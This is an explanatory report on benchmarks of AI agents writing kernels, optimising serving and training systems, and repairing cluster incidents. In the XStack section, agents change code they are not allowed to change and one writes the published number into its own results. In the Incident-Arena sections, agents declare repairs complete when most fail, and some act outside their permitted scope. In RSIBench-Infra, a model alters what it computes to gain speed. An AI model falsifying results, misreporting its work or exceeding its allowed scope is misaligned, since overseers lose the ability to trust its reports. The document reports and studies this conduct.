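No benchmark described here uses a company's private code. When a test uses public code, an agent may find the original solution, as all three models did in a trial of SWE-Serve with internet access. Williams and colleagues then blocked access, but they can't rule out that a model saw the code during training. The models are also more familiar with popular public projects than they can be with a company's internal software.

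CommBench suggests that familiarity matters a lot. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved every task that used NCCL, NVIDIA's standard communication library, and none that used any of three more specialised libraries. Even after five rounds of corrections, it solved none of the tasks for one of these, MSCCL++, and 4% of those for another, ThunderKittens. An AI company could make its private code more familiar to agents by giving them its documentation or training them on the code. Meta already uses KernelEvolve on internal systems, so private code clearly doesn't stop agents entirely, but outsiders have no scores for judging how much it slows them down.

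New chips raise a similar difficulty because models have seen little code for them, but the evidence here is more encouraging than Φ-Bench's 5.4%. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) describes agents that wrote three kernels for FuriosaAI's RNGD chip, which has a new and sparsely documented programming language. The agents summarized the documentation, measured the chip with small test programs and recorded which code the compiler would accept. After 12 days, the kernels were on average 9.3 times as fast as the official versions.

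The official versions may have been poor, so the speedup alone isn't very informative. But each kernel also took at most 1.25 times the clock cycles the chip needs just to move the weights, which leaves little room for improvement. A complete serving engine still requires much more than these three kernels.

Agents may also do better when the problem is set up differently. KernelCraft tests whether they can write kernels for new kinds of chip from a description of the chip's instructions. The system in *Contour* (2026) turns that description into a list of permitted choices, such as how to divide up the work, and the agent only picks among them. The system produced a working kernel in every case on two such chips, and its kernels were 2.86 and 1.13 times as fast as KernelCraft's where both succeeded. A low score on hardware tasks may therefore partly reflect poor tools, which engineers can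 improve without waiting for a better model.

ServerBench comes closest to testing design choices without a reference solution, because the agent can organise its server in any way. But Zhong and colleagues chose the model, the GPUs, the workload and the speed limits, and they set a price on every token. In a company, somebody has to decide how fast the server must be and whether lower GPU costs justify a system that is harder to maintain. The score also leaves out the cost of development.

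None of these tests covers coordination with other engineers. Each agent gets complete instructions and works without colleagues whose plans might change. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that passing their tests can't show that code is easy to maintain or fits the rest of the project, and can't replace a review by the people who run the project. Such tests would also miss the trouble that OpenAI's change to Triton caused for engineers at other companies.

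Upkeep also gets little attention. Shen and colleagues surveyed research on language models for infrastructure and found that most of it is about building things such as kernels. They describe saving and restoring training runs, coping with slow machines, and loading data as largely unexplored.

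## Keeping training and serving systems running

Training and serving systems still need maintenance once they work. During a training run that lasts weeks, chips and network links fail, and some chips return wrong numbers without warning. Upgrading a library can break or slow down code that depends on it. Serving engines have to run day and night, so companies keep an engineer on call to answer alerts. Teams also occasionally have to move working code to a new kind of chip.

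Speed benchmarks leave out nearly all of the work of keeping training and serving systems running. Φ-Bench has a domain for system assurance, but its runs are short and use a single GPU, so few faults arise on their own.

### What breaks in a large training run

The best-known public record of interruptions to a training run comes from Meta, which trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 GPUs. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that unexpected problems interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Hardware failures caused 78% of the interruptions. One bad chip can stop the whole run because the chips have to exchange results at every step. Meta still kept the run productive more than 90% of the time by automating recovery.

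Newer chips fail too. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 B200 GPUs. That is a slightly higher failure rate per GPU than in Llama 3's training, though 17 is too few for a firm comparison.

Meta has since published figures for a larger job. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, list 678 interruptions on about 32,000 GPUs:

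| Cause | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| GPU memory | 22.9% |
| PCIe devices, which plug into the server's main board | 18.0% |
| Server maintenance, reboots and operating-system faults | 17.6% |
| Timeouts in communication between GPUs | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU arithmetic | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 7.1% |
| Numerical errors, including silent data corruption | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 5.3% |
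| Storage drives | 4.4% |
| Everything else | 2.9% |

Ordinary automation dealt with many of these failures by removing the faulty server and restarting the job, which stayed productive 95–97% of the time. Numerical errors were much harder to deal with because a chip with a silent fault keeps running and doesn't set off an alert. Engineers eventually traced all 37 of these interruptions to seven servers, but the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million, and the engineers worked out which server held those weights and tested it. They also wrote a tool that repeats the same training steps on a server, since a healthy server should give identical results each time.

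Other developers have the same problem. Google estimated that silent corruption struck every week or two while it trained Gemini, as *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes.

Some faults slow or freeze a run without crashing it. *Mycroft* (2025) describes runs that halt without an obvious alert and leave GPUs idle until somebody notices. Slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average, according to *MCCL* (2026).

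These problems get worse as clusters grow. If each network link lasted five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 links would have its first failure in under half an hour. Salpekar and colleagues put the actual rate for 100,000 GPUs at one failure from any cause every 18 minutes. Recovery takes up to ten minutes, which can leave as little as eight minutes of training out of every 18, or 44%.

Some of the most valuable maintenance work is design work. Meta divided the cluster into groups that each hold a full copy of the model, so when a chip fails, only its group restarts. This cut the delay from ten minutes to three and raised productive time to 80%. An agent that diagnosed every failure instantly couldn't have saved as much time, because most of the ten minutes went on restarting the job.

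### Upgrades and new hardware

Many failures come from changes that people make. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai et al., 2026) cites a study of a large cloud service in which bugs in code and configuration accounted for 39.5% of serious incidents. An upgrade can also cause problems far from where it was made, as OpenAI's change to Triton did.

In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 203 real library upgrades, each of which had broken a project that used the library. For every task, they confirmed that the project worked with the old version, broke after the upgrade and worked again after the human repair. The agent had to upgrade the library and find out for itself what needed repair. The best system, GPT-5.5 in the Copilot harness, succeeded on 100 of the 203 tasks. Agents often fixed some of the affected files and missed others. Telling them to read the migration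 guide, search the whole project and test their changes raised the best system's pass rate by 15%, to about 115 tasks.

Newer models would probably do better. But only ten of the tasks are in Python, the main language of AI software, and the tests check whether the upgraded code works, not how fast it runs, so an upgrade that made training 5% slower could pass all of them. Functional checks also miss some failures. Spotify reported in September 2026 that an automated upgrade had passed its safety checks and then failed in use.

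Agents are better at moving code to different hardware, at least when they test it properly. Most published AI code uses PyTorch on GPUs, while people usually program Google's TPUs with JAX, another framework. *XStack* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 working PyTorch projects and an empty TPU machine, and asked them to rebuild each project in JAX so that it reproduced a published result. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 15 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 9.

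Opus 5 ran the original experiment to the end and compared its result with the published one before submitting its work. On one project, Sol estimated that the full run would take a few hours and submitted the code without running it. Opus 5 was more thorough but cost $92 per project, compared with $16 for Sol. AI judges rejected 56 of the 102 results that reached the published number, some because the agent had changed code it wasn't allowed to change, and one because the agent had written the published number into its own results.

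TPUs are a mature platform, but *SIGMA* (2025) describes training on accelerators early in their life, where many disruptions fit no known category and existing alerts often miss them. An agent that relies on records of past failures would have much less information to use on such accelerators.

### Tests of diagnosis and repair

Most incident-response benchmarks use ordinary online services, such as web shops, on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. In the simpler ones, the agent gets a recording of an incident and has to find the cause. OpenRCA has 335 such cases. ITBench-AA has 59, which people wrote from real events, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. The agent reads the alerts and other records and has to name the components responsible. When Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) launched in May, frontier models scored below 50%. GPT-5.6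 Sol now leads with 56.2% on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6%.

An agent can also name the right cause without gathering the evidence to establish it. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) replays 754 incidents and checks both an agent's answer and the evidence it gathers. It reports 76% accuracy, but agents completed the chain of evidence in only 38% of cases. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often get "tunnel vision" when debugging the code of distributed systems.

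Benchmarks that use recorded data can't show whether a repair works, as *SREGym* (2026) points out, so others break a live system and let the agent fix it. In AIOpsLab, an early benchmark of this kind with 48 tasks, a repair passes if every service is running afterwards. In the original ITBench, it passes if the alert clears. On SREGym's 90 tasks, the highest success rates are 72.6% for diagnosis and 78.5% for repair.

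Those checks can be too easy to pass, because a service may be running but still losing data, or may fail again at the next restart. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla et al., 2026) therefore keeps sending traffic for three minutes after the agent finishes, restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent hasn't damaged data or changed anything outside its permitted scope. The paper tested ten models on 20 tasks. The best configuration, which used GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of the time. Averaged over all settings, Astra passed 59%, Opus 5.5 54%, Fable 5.1 44% and Opus 5 36%.

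The agents found the problem quickly, making their first correct change after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 55% of runs they made every change in the reference solution, but only 59% of those runs passed. In about half of those failures, the agent declared success before the service had recovered, often with a backlog or damaged records remaining. In nearly all the others, it failed a safety check, for example by raising a limit too far after fixing it. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised the pass rate only from 39.2% to 43.8% and made each run 2.3 times as expensive.

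Real incidents also overlap. In SRE-Marathon, Tian and colleagues introduced about 60 faults in an hour, so around six were active at any time. The agent had to work out from a stream of alerts which symptoms belonged together. The best system, which used fixed rules to group the alerts and called a language model once per turn, scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for recognising and locating faults. A program with no language model scored 33.5, well ahead of Codex and Claude Code. No system repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time.

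The gap between 78.5% on SREGym and 2.4% here partly reflects the test's harsh conditions. Tian and colleagues used two cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, gave them less than two minutes per turn, and removed each fault after four to twelve minutes. The number of faults in a run also seems to matter. One agent fully handled 16.7% of faults when there were only five in a run, and none in the full test. With Kimi K2.5, four of the nine agents also left users with 24–50% more degraded traffic than if nobody had intervened.

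### What agents do in AI clusters

Shen and colleagues found tests of diagnosis on real incidents in AI clusters, but none of whether an agent can then repair the fault. *TSGuard* (2025) describes a system that learns from past on-call records and follows the steps a human expert would take. *ARGUS* (2026), about monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, reports that engineers still have to confirm the root cause. In early trials, language-model agents cut the average diagnosis time from tens of minutes to a few minutes.

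Ordinary software is already very good at diagnosing some failures. Meta's diagnostic tool works out which GPUs are waiting for which others and traces the chain back to the one causing the delay. In a trial with about 1,500 deliberate failures, it identified the right server 97.8% of the time, and an analysis takes under five seconds. Agents can therefore add the most on problems like silent corruption, which still take experts days and which no public benchmark described here covers.

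Deployment tests have a similar gap, as Shen and colleagues found none that uses a training or serving system. DeployBench tests whether agents can install research software on a new machine and get it to work, and the best score is 51.0%. More than half of the failures came from agents stopping before the software worked, much as they did in Incident-Arena.

Automation has gone further in cluster scheduling. SchedMate uses language models to read code, logs and records of earlier jobs so that the scheduler can better predict how long a new job will take. On a real cluster, jobs finished 1.24 times as fast on average. AlphaEvolve wrote a scheduling rule that Google now uses across its data centres, where it recovers 0.7% of the company's total computing capacity. Scheduling is easier to automate because it is closer to optimisation. Engineers can test a rule on old records and inspect it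 before they use it, whereas an agent responding to an incident has to act on a system that is already failing.

### Why maintenance is hard to test

A single machine may run for years without a serious fault, so benchmark designers have to create faults. They can only create the kinds they already know about, and they know the answer in advance. Large-scale failures are also too expensive to reproduce. Even Meta couldn't afford to repeat its measurements of recovery at 100,000 GPUs enough times to filter out the noise.

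Incident-Arena tests repairs with three minutes of traffic. That is reasonable for a web shop, but a training run can continue normally for days after a bad repair. Restoring an earlier checkpoint, for example, stopped DeepSeek-V4's loss spikes only temporarily, but a test that ended as soon as training resumed would have counted the repair as a success.

Companies have much better evidence but keep most of it private. ByteDance's recovery system detected 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 hidden ones in three months, far more cases than any public benchmark contains. A company could test an agent by replaying such records, or by comparing the agent's recommendations during real incidents with what the engineers did, but outsiders would not see the results.

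### What 95% reliability would mean

Suppose an agent resolves 95% of incidents correctly, far better than the 64.3% on Incident-Arena. Over 100 incidents it would make five mistakes on average. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of making none is

0.95^100 ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

At one failure every 18 minutes, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have 100 incidents in 30 hours. The agent would have an even chance of making its first mistake within about four hours. To have a 95% chance of handling all 100 without a mistake, it would need to be right 99.95% of the time. Real mistakes probably cluster, since an agent that misunderstands one kind of fault will get it wrong repeatedly. That makes a perfect record somewhat more likely, but one misunderstanding can also cause a series of bad repairs.

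On DBA-Bench, a test of database repair that Fu and colleagues cite, even human administrators safely repaired only 93.4% of problems, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. So a 95% success rate could be good enough for unsupervised work if mistakes waste little time and somebody notices them. Five failed repairs that each required another ten-minute restart would waste 50 minutes out of 30 hours, less than 3%. But one unnoticed error that spoiled a day of training would waste 2.4 million GPU-hours.

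An agent's own report isn't a reliable way to catch its mistakes. On the Incident-Arena tasks with several faults, agents made only some of the necessary changes in 595 runs. They declared the repair complete in 549 of those runs, but only 15 of the 595 passed. A company would therefore need separate checks. If these caught nine out of ten bad repairs and passed them to an engineer, one bad repair would still go undetected every 200 incidents on average, and the chance of having none in 100 incidents would be about 61%.

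If people had to approve every repair, as Together AI's engineers do for kernels, they would have about 80 approvals a day on such a cluster. A company could instead let the agent replace broken servers by itself and require approval for anything that might corrupt the model or destroy saved work. If numerical errors remained 5.5% of interruptions, they would account for four or five of the 80. Engineers could review that many if the system could identify them. Silent errors are the hardest to recognise, so people would still need to watch a training run even if an agent handled nearly all the routine failures.

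## Whether faster components make whole systems faster

Benchmarks cover optimisation better than maintenance, but many of them measure the speed of a single kernel. To make training or serving cheaper, a developer needs the whole system to run faster, and one kernel may take up only a small part of its running time. So people who agree that agents can write fast kernels can still disagree about how much those kernels are worth.

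### What the kernel benchmarks measure

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can write faster GPU code to replace 250 pieces of PyTorch code. The tasks range from single operations, such as a matrix multiplication, to complete neural networks. The main measure, fastₚ, is the share of a language model's kernels that are correct and more than *p* times as fast as PyTorch, so raising *p* makes the test harder. According to *InferenceBench* (Yeon, Rank and Andriushchenko, 2026), a later benchmark of whole serving systems, leading language models at first beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the KernelBench tasks.

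PyTorch is a weak baseline here because KernelBench runs it in "eager" mode, which doesn't fuse operations. According to *SOLAR* (2026), which describes a tool for calculating speed-of-light limits, PyTorch takes on average 4.3 times as long as the hardware requires on KernelBench's single operations, and 54.6 times as long on its complete models. Code that runs a complete model ten times as fast as PyTorch could therefore still take more than five times as long as the hardware requires.

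PyTorch also has a compiler that fuses many operations automatically. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) found that language models rarely beat automatic compilation on compute-bound operations. They can beat eager (uncompiled) PyTorch on memory-bound ones, where fusion reduces memory reads and writes. A developer who already uses the compiler would therefore gain little from many of the kernels that count as successes. The tasks are also dated. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) points out that KernelBench's complete models include ResNet, BERT and VGG, which are no longer state of the art.

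Xing and colleagues built FlashInfer-Bench from kernels that serving engines use. They ran three open models in SGLang on real users' prompts and kept 1,600 inputs for 41 kernel configurations. The usual baseline is FlashInfer, a library of highly optimised kernels, so beating it means much more than beating eager PyTorch.

The tested models, all from 2025, mostly wrote slower kernels than the library's. GPT-5 was the most reliable, with 83.9% of its results correct. On attention, and on matrix multiplication in Triton, the models' kernels ran at less than half the baseline's speed on more than half of the workloads. The models did about as well as human experts on RMSNorm, a simple operation that rescales a token's numbers. RMSNorm is memory-bound, so a kernel can get close to the maximum speed just by keeping the memory busy.

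Some of the speed of the agents' code came from the compiler. GPT-5 wrote the same matrix multiplication in Triton and in CUDA, NVIDIA's lower-level language, and the Triton version was 4.5 times as fast. Triton's compiler had chosen instructions designed for the newest GPUs, while GPT-5's CUDA code used older ones. Xing and colleagues also gave GPT-5 a description of the standard techniques for fast attention and asked for a CUDA kernel that used them, but none of its ten attempts was correct.

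Agents have improved since then. At the MLSys conference in 2026, teams competed to generate FlashInfer kernels for NVIDIA's newer B200 GPU, and in one mode the agent had to run the whole process itself. SyFI (2026), a winning team from the University of Washington, treats its results as one data point. Wu and colleagues cite a stronger result from the CAKE system, in which agents improve the compiler and the kernels together. Its kernels for a new form of attention averaged 2.05 times the speed of FlashKDA, an existing implementation, across six input sizes.

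SOL-ExecBench measures how much faster a kernel could still run. Lin and colleagues at NVIDIA took its 235 problems from 124 language, image, audio and video models. Of these, 46 cover the backward pass, which most kernel benchmarks leave out. A score of 0.5 means a kernel matches the baseline, and 1 means it reaches the speed-of-light limit, the shortest running time the hardware theoretically allows. NVIDIA's agents had a median score of 0.732 against the PyTorch code they started from, so on a typical problem they removed about 63% of the running time above that limit.

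Lin and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.10) between a kernel's speedup and its distance from the hardware limit. A kernel can be ten times as fast as the PyTorch version and still more than ten times slower than the hardware allows.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law applies to software as well as to research. If a component takes a share *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

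speedup of the whole = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose a kernel takes 20% of a training step and an agent doubles its speed. The step now takes 80% + 10% = 90% of its old time, so it is 1.11 times as fast. The kernel now takes only 11% of the shorter step, so doubling its speed again makes the step only 1.06 times as fast as it was after the first speedup. If the kernel took no time, the step would be only 1.25 times as fast as the original. For the same reason, AlphaEvolve's 23% faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by only about 1%.

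Xing and colleagues tested the link directly by swapping different RMSNorm kernels into SGLang while it served a model with 8 billion weights. With 64 requests at once, FlashInfer's kernel took 0.0112 milliseconds and GPT-5's took 0.0247, about 2.2 times as long. Complete requests took 934 milliseconds with FlashInfer's kernel and 1,055 with GPT-5's, 13% longer. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken up about 11% of the request time with FlashInfer.

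A third kernel, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, doesn't fit this estimate. It took 1.4 times as long as FlashInfer's but made requests only 0.5% slower, which implies a share of about 1%. Xing and colleagues averaged just four requests per measurement, so noise may explain the difference. Both AI-written kernels were slower than FlashInfer's at this batch size, so the experiment shows that a slower kernel slows down a real system, but not that an agent's kernel sped one up.

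Amdahl's law also assumes that changing one component doesn't affect the others, which is often false in an AI system. If a chip has to wait for data from other chips anyway, a faster kernel may only lengthen the wait. But a kernel that uses less memory leaves more room for the KV cache, so the engine can serve more users at once, and the gain may be larger than the kernel's share of the running time would suggest. Developers have to measure the whole system to find out how much a new kernel speeds it up.

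### InferenceBench: a fast server in two hours

In *InferenceBench*, Yeon and colleagues asked agents to set up a complete server. Each agent had one H100, two hours, a small open model called Mistral 7B and no starting code. It could use an existing engine or write its own. There were four scenarios:

- a short wait for the first token after a prompt of about 8,000 tokens
- fast generation of a long answer
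- high throughput with up to 64 requests at once
- a balance of all three.

The server also had to keep at least 95% of the baseline's accuracy on 500 exam questions. Yeon and colleagues ran each agent three times per scenario. A run that failed the checks or left no working server counted as no faster than the baseline.

The baseline was a plain PyTorch server, which is very slow. To see what the agents added, Yeon and colleagues also measured existing engines with their default settings. They also ran automatic searches over vLLM's settings for the same two hours, without a language model. One search chose settings at random, and another, called SMAC, used earlier results to choose what to try next.

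| Method | Overall | First token | Long answer | Throughput | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC search | 11.53× | 4.37× | 15.23× | 46.70× | 5.69× |
| Random search | 10.20× | 4.21× | 11.34× | 41.81× | 5.42× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.08× | 3.47× | 12.03× | 33.93× | 3.01× |
| GLM-5 | 6.20× | 3.44× | 4.45× | 26.36× | 3.66× |
| vLLM, default settings | 4.05× | 1.25× | 2.25× | 48.69× | 1.96× |
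| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.25× | 1.07× | 1.00× | 19.02× | 1.27× |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the fifteen agents, produced a setup that was twice as fast overall as default vLLM, but random search did better than Claude. Eight agents did worse than default vLLM overall, and all fifteen did worse on throughput. Throughput depends on how the scheduler, batches, cache and request arrivals interact, so no single setting reliably improves it.

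The agents knew plenty of techniques but tested very little. Quantisation came up in 96% of the transcripts and chunked prefill in 97%, but the agents used vLLM in 94% of runs, and the median run tried only one set of non-default settings in two hours. When an agent restarted the server, it kept the same settings 81% of the time, which suggests that it was recovering from a crash. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 had trouble with a quantised server, changed two settings without measuring the effect of each, and ended with a server that crashed.

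Agents also found good configurations and then lost them, and 35% of runs failed a check or left no working server. Yeon and colleagues therefore rescored each run by the best valid server measured at any point during it. Opus 4.6's score rose from 3.89× to 7.77×, and the overall score using the best agent in each scenario rose from 8.62× to 12.34×. The best automatic searches, which could also use engines other than vLLM, reached 14.30×.

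Better instructions fixed much of this for Opus 4.7. Yeon and colleagues told agents to measure a baseline first, change one thing at a time, record every result and keep the last 15 minutes for checking. Opus 4.7's score rose from 2.25× to 8.61×, and 11 of its 12 runs passed, up from five. GPT-5.4, which was already fairly reliable, improved only from 5.08× to 5.51×. Opus 4.7's low score therefore came mostly from poor working habits, which a developer can correct with a few sentences in the prompt.

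The comparison is slightly biased towards the automatic searches. People chose which settings to search over, and the reported result was always a configuration that had passed the checks, whereas an agent's failed runs counted against it. The search is still the better choice for a developer who only needs a fast server. An agent is worth using when it does something a search over existing settings can't, such as writing a new kernel.

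Newer models have done a little better. In June, Yeon (2026) announced ten more entries on the benchmark's leaderboard, including Fable 5, and new scores for some older models. A few days later, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) ranked Fable 5, at its low effort setting, first among 22 models, with a score of 8.74×. That is still well below the 11.53× that SMAC reached in the paper, although the new scoring may make the two figures hard to compare. The list predates Opus 5.5, which beat the existing engines on all three models in ServerBench.

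### RSIBench-Infra: improving the official recipes

Wu and colleagues gave agents a harder starting point in RSIBench-Infra, where the baselines are official recipes, the instructions that an engine's developers publish for running or training a particular model. Sixteen of the 20 tasks involve serving models and four involve training them. The models have between 1.7 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters and generate text, speech, video or robot actions. Some tasks run on NVIDIA's H20 GPUs and others on Huawei's Ascend chips. In the largest task, the agent has to speed up Kimi K3 on 32 GPUs as it serves requests modelled on recorded sessions of coding agents.

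An agent has eight hours and may change anything from the launch settings to individual chip instructions. It then packs its changes into a single set of files, which Wu and colleagues apply to a fresh copy of the original system on every machine. A separate job that never loads the agent's files measures quality and speed. This setup makes it much harder for an agent to tamper with the test, and an improvement that worked only on the agent's own machine earns no credit.

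The quality gates are fairly strict, especially for training. In three of the four training tasks, the model's error must stay within 2% of the original's at every update, and the overall size of the gradients within 15%. These checks cover only short runs, so they can't show whether a change would harm a model after weeks of training.

Wu and colleagues tested seven models and counted a result as faster only if the system became more than 1.10 times as fast as the recipe:

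| Model | Faster results | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 16 of 20 | 1.33× |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 of 10 | 1.34× |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 of 20 | 1.28× |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 14 of 20 | 1.21× |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 20 | 1.28× |
| Kimi K3 | 12 of 20 | 1.13× |
| Seed Evolving | 10 of 20 | 1.09× |

Of the 130 results, 86 (66%) passed the 1.10× mark. Another 35 showed a speedup of 10% or less, or a slowdown, and nine scored zero.

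GPT-6 Astra's median speedup of 1.33× means that the same work needs 25% less chip time. The speedup is smaller than those that kernel benchmarks report, but by Amdahl's law it has the same effect as doubling the speed of the parts that take up half the system's running time. Agents can therefore improve whole systems, including ones that the engines' own developers set up.

### Which changes worked

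Wu and colleagues examined what each agent had changed in its final submission. Most submissions combined several changes, so the same submission can appear in several rows of this table:

| Change | Submissions | More than 1.10× as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the cache or memory | 39 | 31 |
| Compiling code, or replaying recorded sequences of kernels | 35 | 31 |
| Moving or arranging data differently | 27 | 20 |
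| Speculative decoding | 23 | 22 |
| Fusing operations | 20 | 15 |
| Switching to another attention implementation | 17 | 16 |
| Dividing the model differently among chips | 17 | 15 |
| Specialised matrix-multiplication kernels | 15 | 15 |
| Communication between chips | 9 | 4 |
| Size of the batches processed at once in training | 7 | 1 |

Skill at writing kernels seems to carry over to whole systems. All 15 submissions with specialised matrix kernels were faster, and Astra made GLM-5.3 1.80 times as fast with a submission that included a new attention kernel. But many of the gains came from using existing engines better. Qwen3.8-Max made a model called Inkling 3.33 times as fast by turning on the model's built-in speculative decoding, giving the KV cache more GPU memory and keeping part of the cache in the host computer's memory.

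Some of the changes couldn't come up in a single-GPU kernel benchmark. The starting setup for Kimi K3 used tensor parallelism across all 32 GPUs, so data had to travel between four machines within every layer. Astra and Seed Evolving both switched to four pipeline stages of eight GPUs each, which reduces that traffic. An agent that only knew how to write kernels might have spent eight hours speeding up the arithmetic without reducing the time the GPUs spent waiting for data.

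The success rates probably make the techniques look more dependable than they are. Wu and colleagues counted only changes still active in the final submission, so they would have left out an attempt in which an agent tried speculative decoding, saw no benefit and removed it. When a submission had several changes, the table also can't show how much each one contributed.

The largest speedup was on LLaDA2.1-mini, an unusual model that refines blocks of text over several steps instead of writing one token at a time. Opus 5.5 made it 6.11 times as fast, partly by reusing work between steps. The starting recipe reached only about 14% of the estimated hardware limit. Several other recipes already reached more than 60% of theirs, so no agent could have come close to a sixfold speedup on those.

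### The nine zeros

Four of the nine zeros came from systems that failed to start properly in the fresh environment, all on tasks with two machines. A change to such a system has to work on every machine at once, so it can fail in more ways. A kernel benchmark on one GPU would never reveal these failures.

In another four cases, the system failed the quality gate. Three of these were training tasks, although training accounts for only 26 of the 130 results. In one of them, Qwen3.8-Max made training 1.25 times as fast but got no credit because its changes altered how the model trained. The sample is small, but it suggests that speeding up training without changing the result is harder than speeding up serving.

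Seed Evolving received the ninth zero, after speeding up a speech model partly by removing a penalty that discourages repetition. The speech was still clear enough to pass the automatic check, but Wu and colleagues rejected the submission because it had changed what the model was supposed to compute.

### How far the results generalise

Each model attempted each RSIBench-Infra task only once, so the ranking is uncertain. In InferenceBench, the same agent could produce an excellent server in one run and a broken one in the next, and a few such failures would be enough to reorder the models in the middle of the RSIBench-Infra table. Wu and colleagues also could not identify a new optimisation in seven of the 86 faster results. Those speedups might be due to differences between the fixed baseline and the agent's actual starting point, or to random variation.

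Opus 5.5's 8 out of 10 isn't directly comparable with Astra's 16 out of 20, because Wu and colleagues left out of Opus 5.5's score the ten tasks on which Anthropic's safety filter stopped it. Those ten include all five tasks with more than one machine, so the score doesn't measure how well Opus 5.5 works on large distributed systems.

For the serving tasks, Wu and colleagues also gave agents a written method for finding bottlenecks and testing changes, along with advice on the particular engine and hardware. A company would do the same, but someone who knew the work had to write the method, and Opus 4.7's improvement on InferenceBench shows how much such instructions can matter. The failure rate was 7% here, compared with 35% in InferenceBench. The instructions, the working baseline, the longer time limit and the newer models may all have contributed to the lower rate, but nobody has tested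 their effects separately.

The serving tests also send few requests for hardware of this scale. The text-replay tests send at most four at a time, and some, including the one for Kimi K3, send only one. With so few requests, speculative decoding can use arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle, but a busy service would already be using that capacity to serve other users. Speculative decoding, one of the most successful changes in the benchmark, might therefore help much less there.

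Official recipes can also leave a lot of room for improvement, especially on new hardware. NVIDIA reports that its partner Nebius, running DeepSeek-R1 in the industry benchmark MLPerf, got up to 2.7 times as many tokens from a GB300 system as NVIDIA's first submissions had from the same kind of system six months earlier. This was a best case, and NVIDIA doesn't say how much of the work agents did. If an agent finds an improvement in eight hours that an engine's developers would have found a few months later, it saves those months of higher costs, but the advantage ends once everyone has the new version.

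## Whether agents keep improving over long runs

Most of the speed tests described so far gave agents eight hours or less, while engineers may work on the same system for weeks. A short test makes agents look more useful than they are if they find the easy improvements in an afternoon and then get stuck, and less useful than they are if they keep finding improvements.

### People and agents in 2024

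METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, November 2024) provided the best early evidence that agents get stuck. It compared agents with human experts on seven AI research engineering tasks. Each agent and expert got a starting solution, a machine with one to six H100 GPUs and a way to check their score. Two of the tasks, speeding up a fine-tuning script and writing a fast kernel, were infrastructure work. The human results came from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts.

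| Total time | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts scored slightly higher than the best agents |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

People seemed to make much better use of extra time than agents did. Wijk and colleagues calculated the 32-hour result by taking the best of four eight-hour attempts, each by a different expert, so nobody worked on a task for 32 hours. The improvement between two and eight hours is better evidence of persistence, because the experts made that progress within a single attempt.

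The agents, built on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. Most of these solutions scored close to zero, but a few were excellent. Both models wrote a faster kernel than any of the nine experts who tried that task.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

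### Infrathon: up to 24 hours on one problem

*Infrathon*, released in November 2026, directly tests whether agents can keep improving AI infrastructure. Its 25 tasks come from open-source software and research projects and are divided into three levels. In each of the eleven operator tasks, the agent has 12 hours to speed up a single computation or data transfer. The five module tasks each involve one component of a fixed pipeline, and the nine system tasks each involve a complete training or serving workflow. The agent has 24 hours for each module or system task.

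Most of the scores have no fixed maximum, so an agent can keep trying to raise them. For operators, the score is usually the number of useful operations per second. For several system tasks, it is instead a model's improvement divided by the hours spent training it. In one, a small model learns mathematics from a larger one, and the score is the percentage points of accuracy it gains per hour. The agent can raise this score by making the training faster or by making the small model learn more from it.

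An agent develops its code with public tests and can submit versions throughout the run. A separate set of machines scores each version on private tests and returns the result. The 150 runs, one for each of six models on each task, had a budget of 11,376 GPU-hours. The scoring machines took up 6,768 of those hours, more than the agents' own machines did.

The researchers couldn't average such different scores, so they ranked the six models on each task. A rank score of 100 means first place on every task, and 0 means last on every task.

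| Model | Final rank score | Tasks won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2 | 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54.4 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 40.8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30.4 | 0 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 8.0 | 0 |

Astra led after a quarter of the time, with 84.0 to Opus 5.5's 79.2. By halfway, Opus 5.5 led 89.6 to 80.0, and it then extended its lead. A developer who chose between them based on a short test would have picked the model that did worse in the end.

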